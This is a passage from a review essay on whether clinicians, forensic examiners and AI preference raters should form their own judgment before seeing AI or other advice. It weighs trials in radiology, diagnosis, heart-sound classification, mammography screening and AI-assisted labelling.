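Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI tool. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave its confidence in each finding as a percentage, and a red triangle flagged anything at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray. The other eight marked their findings first, then clicked a button to see the AI's output and could revise their answers.

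These eight made 10,560 judgments between them and changed only 70. They had disagreed with the AI on roughly 1,300 findings, so they gave way in about one disagreement in 20. In 47 of the revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it hadn't flagged.

The AI-first group followed the AI slightly more, agreeing with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% in the commit-first group (P = 0.04, one-sided). The flags themselves also seem to have influenced the AI-first group. When the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, too low for a flag, this group marked the finding as present 20% of the time. When confidence was only slightly higher, between 60% and 65%, and the finding was flagged, they did so 48% of the time. The commit-first group's figure also rose, from 25% to 40%, even though those radiologists rarely acted on a flag, so some of the AI-first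 group's increase must come from differences between the X-rays.

The extra agreement came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical to the animal's health, the AI-first group marked it 76% of the time and the commit-first group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists in both groups took more care over critical findings.

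Overall accuracy was 91% for AI-first and 90% for commit-first, while the AI alone scored 94%. These figures are a weak measure of skill because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for findings the AI got right and those it got wrong, but only for findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. The correct answers are most reliable for those findings because they came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

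| Accuracy on low-disagreement findings (standard error) | AI-first | Commit-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | 62% (2) | 66% (4) |
| AI right | 96% (1) | 94% (1) |

Committing first raised accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right, so the gains and losses balance when the AI's accuracy is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or about 67%. This AI was far more accurate than that. If an AI were right 94% of the time, the same rates would mean catching two or three more of its errors per 1,000 findings but losing about 19 correct answers. Committing first would then be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least about eight times as much harm as a lost correct answer.

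The standard errors are too large to rely on the 67% break-even point. The gain of 4 points has a standard error of about 4.5, and the loss of 2 points has one of about 1.4, so there may have been no gain or loss. The published percentages are also rounded to whole numbers, and the unrounded ones could put the break-even point anywhere from 50% to 83%. Still, the pattern matches the nutrition experiment, in which forcing also helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right.

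The radiologists could also say that they would want a colleague's opinion on a finding. When they marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the commit-first group wanted a second opinion in 9% of cases and the AI-first group in 22%, even though committing first makes every disagreement with the AI visible. Both figures are imprecise, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they are consistent with the low number of revisions. Fogliato and colleagues think that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, which makes it easy to disregard advice that arrives afterwards. The commit-first group found the AI useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% for the AI-first group.

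Fogliato and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the AI-first order and adding a safeguard. For example, a radiologist who disagrees with the AI on a critical finding might have to write down why, or a second radiologist might have to review the case. This would catch some cases in which the radiologist wrongly overrules the AI, but none in which she wrongly agrees with it, which are the cases commit-first is supposed to prevent.

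### Physicians working with a language model

The veterinary AI gave only flags and percentages, whereas *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to explain its reasoning, criticise the physician's and discuss the case. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were residents. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients.

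The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave them its analysis and a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with points for and against each. They then had to keep or revise their answers. Two physicians graded all the answers without knowing which group they came from.

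AI-first physicians scored 85% and commit-first physicians 82%. The difference was not significant (P = 0.22), but the trial could reliably detect only differences of 10 points or more. Both scores were higher than the 75% the commit-first physicians had scored on their first answers, before they saw the AI's analysis. Some of the commit-first group's improvement may have come simply from returning to the case, as in the debiasing trials, although the average gain in those trials was smaller.

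Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that matters most to a patient, were 8.9 points higher with AI-first than with commit-first (P = 0.026). This was one of at least four secondary outcomes, and a standard correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125. Everett and colleagues also used a t-test here, which, unlike their main analysis, doesn't account for the same physician completing several cases. The result is a reason to doubt that commit-first is better for these decisions, but it doesn't establish that AI-first is better.

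The trial can't show which order catches more AI errors, because the researchers did not report scores separately for cases the AI got right and wrong. The AI alone averaged 87%, much higher than the unaided physicians, so whichever order leads physicians to use the AI more has an advantage. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first could still notice its mistakes. One pointed out that the system had described the patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold.

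The order in which the physicians worked was not the only difference between the groups. The AI often repeated the commit-first physicians' answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, so those physicians may have received a worse second opinion.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and another 19 were residents. The researchers told participants that the AI providing recommendations had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last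 ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation just before hearing each recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could listen and answer again. All could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

As the AI got worse, the average accuracy of the people using it fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Committing first made no significant difference overall (P = 0.72), but its effect changed across the blocks (P = 0.04). In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the AI-first group was right on 65% of recordings and the commit-first group on 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

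The commit-first group's first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so these participants could still tell normal hearts from abnormal ones. They lost accuracy after seeing the AI's recommendation. In the last block, the AI disagreed with every correct first answer and agreed with every incorrect one, so participants who switched to its answer gave up a correct one they had already written down.

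The last block is only weak evidence that committing first does harm. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point difference of about 27 points worse to 2 points better, and each person judged only ten recordings in that block. It is safer to conclude that committing first failed to protect people when they most needed it.

#### Falling confidence

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In the commit-first group, confidence in the first answers fell across the blocks even though accuracy held up. Suppose a physician correctly hears a murmur and records "abnormal". Early in the experiment, the AI nearly always agrees with her correct answers. Later it contradicts more and more of them, and nobody tells her who is right. If she believes that the AI is 96% accurate, she would sensibly conclude that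 she is bad at the task. Committing first may even have increased participants' self-doubt by giving them a clear record of being contradicted.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain, as Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, and no group worked without the AI, so tiredness or a long run of judgments without feedback could also have reduced confidence. Across both groups, trust in the AI fell by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and confidence in the answers given after seeing the recommendation fell by 0.35. Schlicker and colleagues write that confidence fell faster than trust, by which they mean that the decline in confidence showed up one block earlier.

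#### Mismatched sound and image

In the last block, the researchers also swapped each recording's visual display of the sound for one from a different recording, to give an extra clue that the system had broken down. As a result, they can't tell whether the worsening AI or the mismatched display produced the pattern.

The mismatch doesn't seem to have made the recordings harder to judge, since commit-first participants saw it when they first answered and still answered accurately. But it may have made them less sure of what they had heard and easier to persuade. The AI-first group saw the same mismatch, so it can explain the gap between the groups only if its effect depended on whether people had already answered.

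#### Few people noticed

After the experiment, only three people in each group mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed changes in the system, ten people in the AI-first group and eight in the commit-first group said yes. Committing first let people compare their answers with the AI's throughout the experiment, but it did not help them notice the decline.

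A computer could easily have detected the failure by comparing physicians' first answers with the AI's. Suppose a physician is right on 75% of recordings, whatever the AI's answer. She would disagree with the AI on 30% of recordings in the first block, 45% in the second, 50% in the third and 75% in the last. A hospital that collected first answers from all its physicians could watch for such a rise, even if each physician blamed herself. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions, because they are better placed to do so than physicians treating patients under time pressure. Commit-first could supply the data for that monitoring even if it didn't improve any diagnoses at the time. It would be most useful for detecting a sudden failure like this one, and less useful for rare errors that hardly change the overall rate of disagreement.

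### Experiments whose conclusions favour committing first

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to commit to a diagnosis first or see the AI's suggestion first. Each physician diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The commit-first group answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI-first group saw the suggestion before answering, then reconsidered after the researchers hid it, so that everyone made two decisions.

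Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the orders (P = 0.57), although the confidence interval allows a difference of up to 9 points. A parallel experiment asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy differed by half a point between the orders, and the interval excludes a difference of more than about 3 points in either direction. However, AI-first participants gave their final answers without the AI on the screen, which is not how most clinicians would use such a tool.

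Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit first, because AI-first increased the number of "deferential" participants, those who gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher with AI-first. But the experiment had eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 physicians in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. The increases among lay people were not statistically significant.

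The measure also counts lack of knowledge as deference. Without AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and each saw two or three AI errors. If the cases the AI got wrong were as hard as the rest, about three-quarters of physicians would have missed them all on their own. Most of these physicians would count as deferential even if the AI had never influenced them. The low starting accuracy also weakens the paper's conclusion that physicians resist wrong advice. Incorrect suggestions barely reduced their accuracy, but it was already too low to fall much.

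The best evidence for having clinicians commit to a judgment first comes from an experiment by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025). *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, physicians who received it along with the clinical information, and physicians who received none. All of them thought aloud. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate.

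The recordings of their reasoning suggest why. Physicians who committed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. Supporters of commit-first hope for this result because it means physicians became more discerning, not just more sceptical.

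Thinking aloud can't explain the difference, because every group did it. But it may have made committing first work better than it would in a clinic. Many of the veterinary radiologists seem to have glanced at the AI's answer and moved on, which a physician can't easily do when she has to talk through her reasoning.

### When a first answer holds

After committing to a judgment first, the veterinary radiologists kept nearly all their answers, including many that an accurate AI could have corrected. The people listening to heart sounds also committed first, but they changed correct answers to follow an AI that was failing.

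Experience might explain this. The radiologists were doing their daily job and had a median of nine years' experience. Nearly half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience, and on average they rated their skill with a stethoscope at 3 out of 5. Recording an answer first does little to keep people from being swayed if they doubt that answer. But experience made no difference to the results within Schlicker's sample, and the two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether experience was the cause.

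Experienced clinicians sometimes give AI too little weight even when they don't have to commit to an answer first. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one common measure, the AI outperformed 78% of them. Yet according to the report, AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they underweighted its advice. A procedure that leads such clinicians to shift even less toward the AI's advice would probably make them less accurate.

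Rajpurkar proposed that the AI handle the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians would have to form a judgment first, and confident ones would not abandon correct answers because of the AI's advice. But the advice could not correct their confident mistakes either, so the proposal's value depends on how well clinicians know when they are likely to be wrong.

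The kind of advice may matter as much as the kind of clinician. The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage and a triangle, and the heart-sound group saw a single word, so neither group could examine the AI's reasoning. Everett's physicians could, and they revised much more successfully. After they read the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Lambe's medical students, who reconsidered their diagnoses without an outside opinion, changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

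This fits with Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's explanation of why people discount advice. A commit-first procedure probably needs to show the AI's reasons afterwards, or a clinician who disagrees can judge the advice only by the AI's reputation. Reasons alone don't make commit-first the better order, though, since both of Everett's groups had them and the commit-first group did no better.

### Brode's recommendation

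According to Bihorac, W. Michael Brode recommends in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that clinicians form an assessment before consulting AI, and he asks developers to design their software to allow this. The table compares this advice with the three trials with usable figures. A positive number means the commit-first group did better. The intervals for Fogliato and Schlicker are approximations from their published standard errors and standard deviations.

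| What the trial measured | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fogliato: findings the AI got wrong | 4 | −5 to 13 |
| Fogliato: findings the AI got right | −2 | −5 to 1 |
| Everett: whole score | −3 | −8 to 2 |
| Everett: final diagnosis and next steps | −9 | −16 to −1 |
| Schlicker: last block, AI always wrong | −13 | −27 to 2 |

The figures don't support committing first as a way to make diagnoses more accurate. Only one of the five differences favours it, and that one could easily be chance. But the trials were small, most of the intervals are wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit, and Yin's experiment did find one. So Brode's advice is still reasonable for a clinician who knows the subject well and is using an AI that often errs. It looks worse for a clinician whose AI is much more accurate than she is, unless the AI's errors are very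 harmful.

These experiments also required clinicians to record an answer, while Brode asks only that they have an opportunity to form one. Without a written answer, a physician might be freer to change her mind, but the hospital would have no disagreements to count, and a busy physician could skip forming a judgment at all.

Another reason for clinicians to assess first is to preserve their own skills, and a single session of cases can't measure whether it does. Bihorac describes a study by Fan and colleagues in which fourth-year medical students in China practised with different kinds of AI or with none. A week after AI access ended, they tried one difficult case. Of the students who had started with an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% reached the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had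 practised without AI.

People may therefore need more than time alone with a hard case to learn from it. Prompting the physician to explain why she suspected ALS and how she interpreted the drooping eyelids might teach her more than giving her an empty box for her diagnosis. The study did not test having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Doing so might teach them more than working alone because they would see where they went wrong.

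Bihorac recommends that hospitals choosing a diagnostic tool see a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression of the same case before either sees the other's, and then look at what happens when the two disagree. This would avoid the main flaw in Everett's comparison. To test the effect of order, the hospital would also need to show some physicians the AI's answer first and include enough cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI errs on 5% of cases, 1,000 cases would include only about 50 errors to divide between the two groups.

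## Reading first in practice: breast screening and forensic laboratories

Experiments on whether people should judge a case before or after seeing advice have involved at most a few hundred clinicians, usually in a single session. Breast screening and forensic science have both used rules requiring people to judge first in real work, and screening programmes have published results for hundreds of thousands of women. However, screening studies mostly count cancers found, which may not show how often radiologists catch the AI's errors.

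### The second-reader rule

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a medical image that might be abnormal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such system for mammograms, ImageChecker, in June 1998. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the radiologist was to see the marks only after finishing her initial reading. They were meant to help her overlook less by showing her areas that might deserve a second look. When FDA approved a similar product, MammoReader, in 2002, it again specified that the marks be used "after the initial reading has been completed". Radiologists call software used this way a second reader.

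This is close to commit-first, but the approvals required radiologists to complete a reading and did not mention recording it, so a radiologist could glance at the image, form a vague impression and turn on the marks.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises manufacturers on testing such software, lists the timing of the marks among the factors that may affect how well clinicians perform. For second-reader products, it suggests that clinicians read each image without the marks and then immediately again with them. For products that show marks throughout the reading, it suggests separate sessions with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Both designs compare reading with the software to reading without it, so a manufacturer could follow either one without learning whether the same marks would work better with the other timing.

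FDA has also approved products that don't follow the second-reader rule. In March 2017, it approved PowerLook Tomo Detection for radiologists to use while reading three-dimensional breast images. The product blends its detections into a picture that the radiologist views.

### The record of the older software

By 2008, American radiologists were using computer-aided detection on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. An earlier study covered 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted the detection software ImageChecker during that period. Afterwards, their radiologists recalled more women for further tests and the biopsy rate rose by 20%, but they found about as many cancers as before (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, against 4.15). Their sensitivity, the share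 of cancers they caught, appeared to rise, but this could be due to chance because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer.

A follow-up covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used the software. NEJM Clinician reports that recalls rose slightly and sensitivity did not change. In another comparison, 271 radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it between 2003 and 2009. The software did not improve accuracy on any measure.

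| Comparison | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Recalls per 100 without | Recalls per 100 with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven facilities before and after adoption, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| Follow-up at 90 centres, 1998–2006 | unchanged | unchanged | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 271 radiologists, digital mammograms, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 9.1 | 8.7 |

An English randomized trial had results more favorable to the software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one radiologist using the software with two radiologists working without it, among 31,057 women. The single radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers and the pair found 87.7%, but the single radiologist recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The trial varied the number of radiologists, so it doesn't show when they should see the software's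 marks.

The American results are a poor test of judging first, because the software's marks were nearly always wrong and could not have been very useful in any order of reading. Even on the most optimistic estimate of the software's benefit, radiologists would have had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they found.

Current systems are much better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI alone identified 54% of the cancers, including some that were found only later, while the first radiologist identified 44%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, slightly fewer than the radiologist's 95.2%.

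### Whether radiologists read first

If radiologists finish their own reading before looking at the software's marks, the marks should only increase the number of cancers they find. Radiologists could still miss cancers they would have found without the software if they withdrew suspicions about areas it had not marked, or read less carefully because they expected help.

Some of the American data suggest that radiologists may have looked at the software's marks too early. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. In an experiment by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were also less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked, at least for lesions without calcium deposits. But the first result comes from a subgroup, and those radiologists may have used the software on harder cases.

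There is little direct evidence of how radiologists used the software in practice. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) noted in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that researchers had largely overlooked how clinics implemented it. The researchers who studied the 43 facilities knew when each one had adopted the software, but not whether a radiologist had used it on a particular mammogram or when she had looked at the marks. Busy people tend to skip steps when they can, so many of these radiologists may not have followed the rule to read the mammogram before looking at the marks.

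### Germany's safety net

A more recent system enforces the order in software. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system made by Vara.

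When this AI classified an examination as suspicious with high confidence, it showed nothing until the radiologist had given her own verdict. If she called the examination normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject it. The AI flagged 3,959 examinations for this "safety net", and radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 of them. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

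Radiologists therefore saw about 11 alerts for each cancer, a manageable number compared with the thousands of false marks from older software. They accepted 48% of the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists who committed first gave way in only about one disagreement in 20. One reason may be that the safety net alerted radiologists only when the AI was very confident. It also required them to respond, and accepting an alert did not automatically mean recalling the woman, as about half of the accepted alerts led to no recall.

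Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of these cancers. They also don't know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Two or three years of follow-up should show which of the women with rejected alerts had cancer.

#### The "normal" tag

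The safety net makes the first reading look more independent of the AI than it was. The AI also tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. A missing tag was also informative, because radiologists in the AI group found cancer in about 16 of every 1,000 women without the tag, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 overall.

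PRAIM therefore combined two procedures. Radiologists made their own judgment before seeing the AI's result on the examinations it rated most suspicious, but they saw its result first on those it classified as normal. The second group is more relevant to oversight, because a cancer there is an AI error for the radiologist to catch.

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 13 per 100,000. Radiologists in the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI software, found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. We would expect this difference if the tag made radiologists less vigilant. But the numbers of cancers are small, the examinations were not assigned at random, and some control-group radiologists had probably seen the tag before switching to other software. The AI group also recalled a slightly higher share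 of women with a normal tag (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't fit with lower vigilance.

Besides finding the 20 cancers, checking the examinations tagged normal led to 1,885 recalls in which doctors found no cancer, or about 94 for each cancer found. Counting only these two outcomes, the check is worthwhile if missing a cancer does at least 94 times as much harm as recalling a healthy woman. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. With radiologists reading everything, detection was 17.6% higher.

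The 17.6% increase, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, depends on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and some used it for those it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without.

### Sweden's AI-first trial

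In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists could see the AI's output from the start of each reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas if the score was 8 or more. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Among nearly 106,000 randomly assigned women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (P = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

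The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has missed them and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If seeing the AI's score first had made radiologists much worse at finding cancer, this rate should have risen. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so an increase of up to 18% is possible.

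These results show that an AI-first procedure can work well overall, but not that radiologists resisted the AI's mistakes. The extra cancers found with the AI's help could outweigh cancers that radiologists missed after seeing a low score. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnieEurope that her team is still studying how AI influences radiologists as they read.

Other programmes have not shown the first two radiologists the AI's reading at all. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which examinations with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) reports that Ng, Oberije and colleagues also added an AI to two human readers and sent the cases it flagged for further review. They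 estimated that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Like the hybrid confirmation tree, these procedures keep the first judgments independent and do not rely on the same person to change her mind.

### The trace before the suspect

Forensic examiners have a similar problem even without AI. In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The Justice Department's Inspector General later found that circular reasoning played a role. According to an account quoted in *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI Laboratory increased its focus on a "linear approach" partly in response to that finding.

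A fingerprint examiner reasons in a circle when she sees a feature in the suspect's clear print, goes back to the smudged print from the scene and finds something like it, then counts the resemblance as evidence of a match. Linear sequential unmasking is designed to prevent this. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner first studies the trace alone and records its distinctive features, and only then sees the suspect's sample. After that, she can change her original analysis only within limits and must document any changes.

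Suppose she marks nine features in the smudged print and notices a tenth after seeing the suspect's print. The tenth may be real, since a clear print can help someone interpret a poor one. But her notes show that she found it only after she knew what to look for, so a colleague can give it less weight.

Adding such limits to a commit-first procedure might have protected Schlicker's heart-sound participants from the failing AI, but it could also have stopped Everett's physicians from making useful revisions. For AI oversight, requiring overseers to document their changes, without restricting what changes they make, would be easier to justify.

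An expanded version of the procedure sets the order in which experts see all the evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), they should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before the suspect's writing. Some laboratories also withhold irrelevant information entirely, such as photographs of the victims. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) notes a persistent objection that context makes decisions more accurate. But it also describes Bill Thompson's model, in which irrelevant information lowers examiners' threshold for declaring a match and can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

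#### Evidence for the bias, not the remedy

There is good evidence that such information can influence examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners tended to abandon their own earlier matches after receiving information suggesting the prints did not match. It also cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

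Information from a machine can have the same effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), people compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, each shown with a similarity score assigned at random. They thought the candidates with higher scores looked more like the perpetrator. 74% identified one of the candidates as the perpetrator, although all three were presumably innocent. Some people would have picked a wrong face without the scores, so the 74% doesn't measure the scores' effect.

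None of these figures measures how many errors sequential unmasking prevents, and there don't seem to be published error rates from laboratories before and after they adopted it. Such rates would be hard to collect because examiners in real cases rarely learn for certain whether they were right. The error in Mayfield's case was discovered because Spanish police matched the fingerprint to someone else.

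### Other changes besides the order

Cancer detection rose 29% in MASAI and 17.6% in PRAIM, but the programmes differed in too many other ways for this to show that AI-first reading works better. They used different AI systems, and MASAI replaced two radiologists with one for most women. PRAIM's radiologists, in Germany, were recalling about 4% of women and MASAI's, in Sweden, about 2%, so they had different thresholds for suspicion to begin with. PRAIM's radiologists also chose when to use the AI, while MASAI randomly assigned women to screening with or without it.

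Updating or recalibrating the AI can matter as much as changing the procedure, because it alters which cases the AI gets wrong and how often radiologists disagree with it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that a newer version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. When the National Health Service sites installed Google's system, the researchers found they needed to recalibrate the threshold at which it flagged an examination as suspicious.

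Forensic laboratories have a similar problem. FBI examiners who adopted a linear approach after the Mayfield case also knew that a famous mistake had embarrassed their laboratory, so they might have been more careful whatever order they worked in.

A screening programme could isolate the effect of reading order by randomizing it while keeping the AI system and its thresholds fixed. England's new trial of AI in breast screening should be large enough, with nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). If the trial assigned half the women to each order and radiologists found about 6 cancers per 1,000, it could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.5 per 1,000.

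It would still show little about how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, because at the rate in PRAIM's AI group, radiologists in each half would find only about 27 cancers that the AI had tagged as normal.

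## Evidence from human raters and model judges

A radiologist can reach a verdict before seeing the AI's output, but a preference rater can't, because that output is what she is judging. She can instead work out her own answer or write down what a good answer would have to contain before she reads the responses, or rate the responses before she sees an AI's critique or suggested label.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned preference raters either to do one of these things or to see the AI's material first. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people labelled text, reviewed code or checked facts with an AI's help. In most of these, people saw the AI's material before making their own judgment.

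### What a preference rater can commit to

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed raters two responses to a question about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". One explained that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The other described Lucifer as a planet, the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. A rater who had already written "Venus, seen before dawn" could check both responses against her note. But if she remembered only the verse in Isaiah that uses the name, she might mark down the better response for not mentioning the verse.

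Writing criteria is less demanding, because the rater can ask for "an explanation of where the name comes from, with no factual errors" without knowing the answer. It also protects her less, because both responses may seem to meet her criteria if she can't tell whether Lucifer is a planet. Rating the responses before opening an AI's critique is closest to what clinicians did in the experiments on who judges first.

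Raters may not hold such ratings firmly. In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose the Venus explanation, then praised the other response as specific and accurate when told they had chosen it.

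This could make commit-first weaker or safer for preference raters. A rater who barely remembers her choice is unlikely to defend it stubbornly against a good critique, but she may also fail to defend it against a bad one. Wu's participants also had to rely on memory, because the page showed only one response. A commit-first tool could show raters their own ratings and reasons next to the critique. Wu recommends having raters set out explicit criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

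Developers use these ratings to train reward models to predict which response people prefer. The usual check on a reward model may not reveal that raters have been deferring to an AI. When Wu swapped a random 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the weakest preferences nearly destroyed the reward signal. A developer comparing commit-first with AI-first should therefore include some items with known answers and score the raters on those.

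### Labels that the AI suggests

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggestions can shift people's labels. They had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations, most of them about New Yorkers' experiences and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Some worked alone, while others saw the model's suggested labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept every label that at least three chose.

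Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page presented them. The number of excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 out of 200. All five people agreed in 38% of cases when the page highlighted the suggestions in advance, compared with 8% without suggestions. The high agreement came partly from giving everyone the same suggestions, so it is a weaker sign of reliable labels than researchers usually assume.

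The task was subjective, so nobody can say how many of the extra labels were mistakes, but the effect on evaluation is clearer. Schroeder and colleagues compared the same GPT-4 labels with two sets of human labels, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions.

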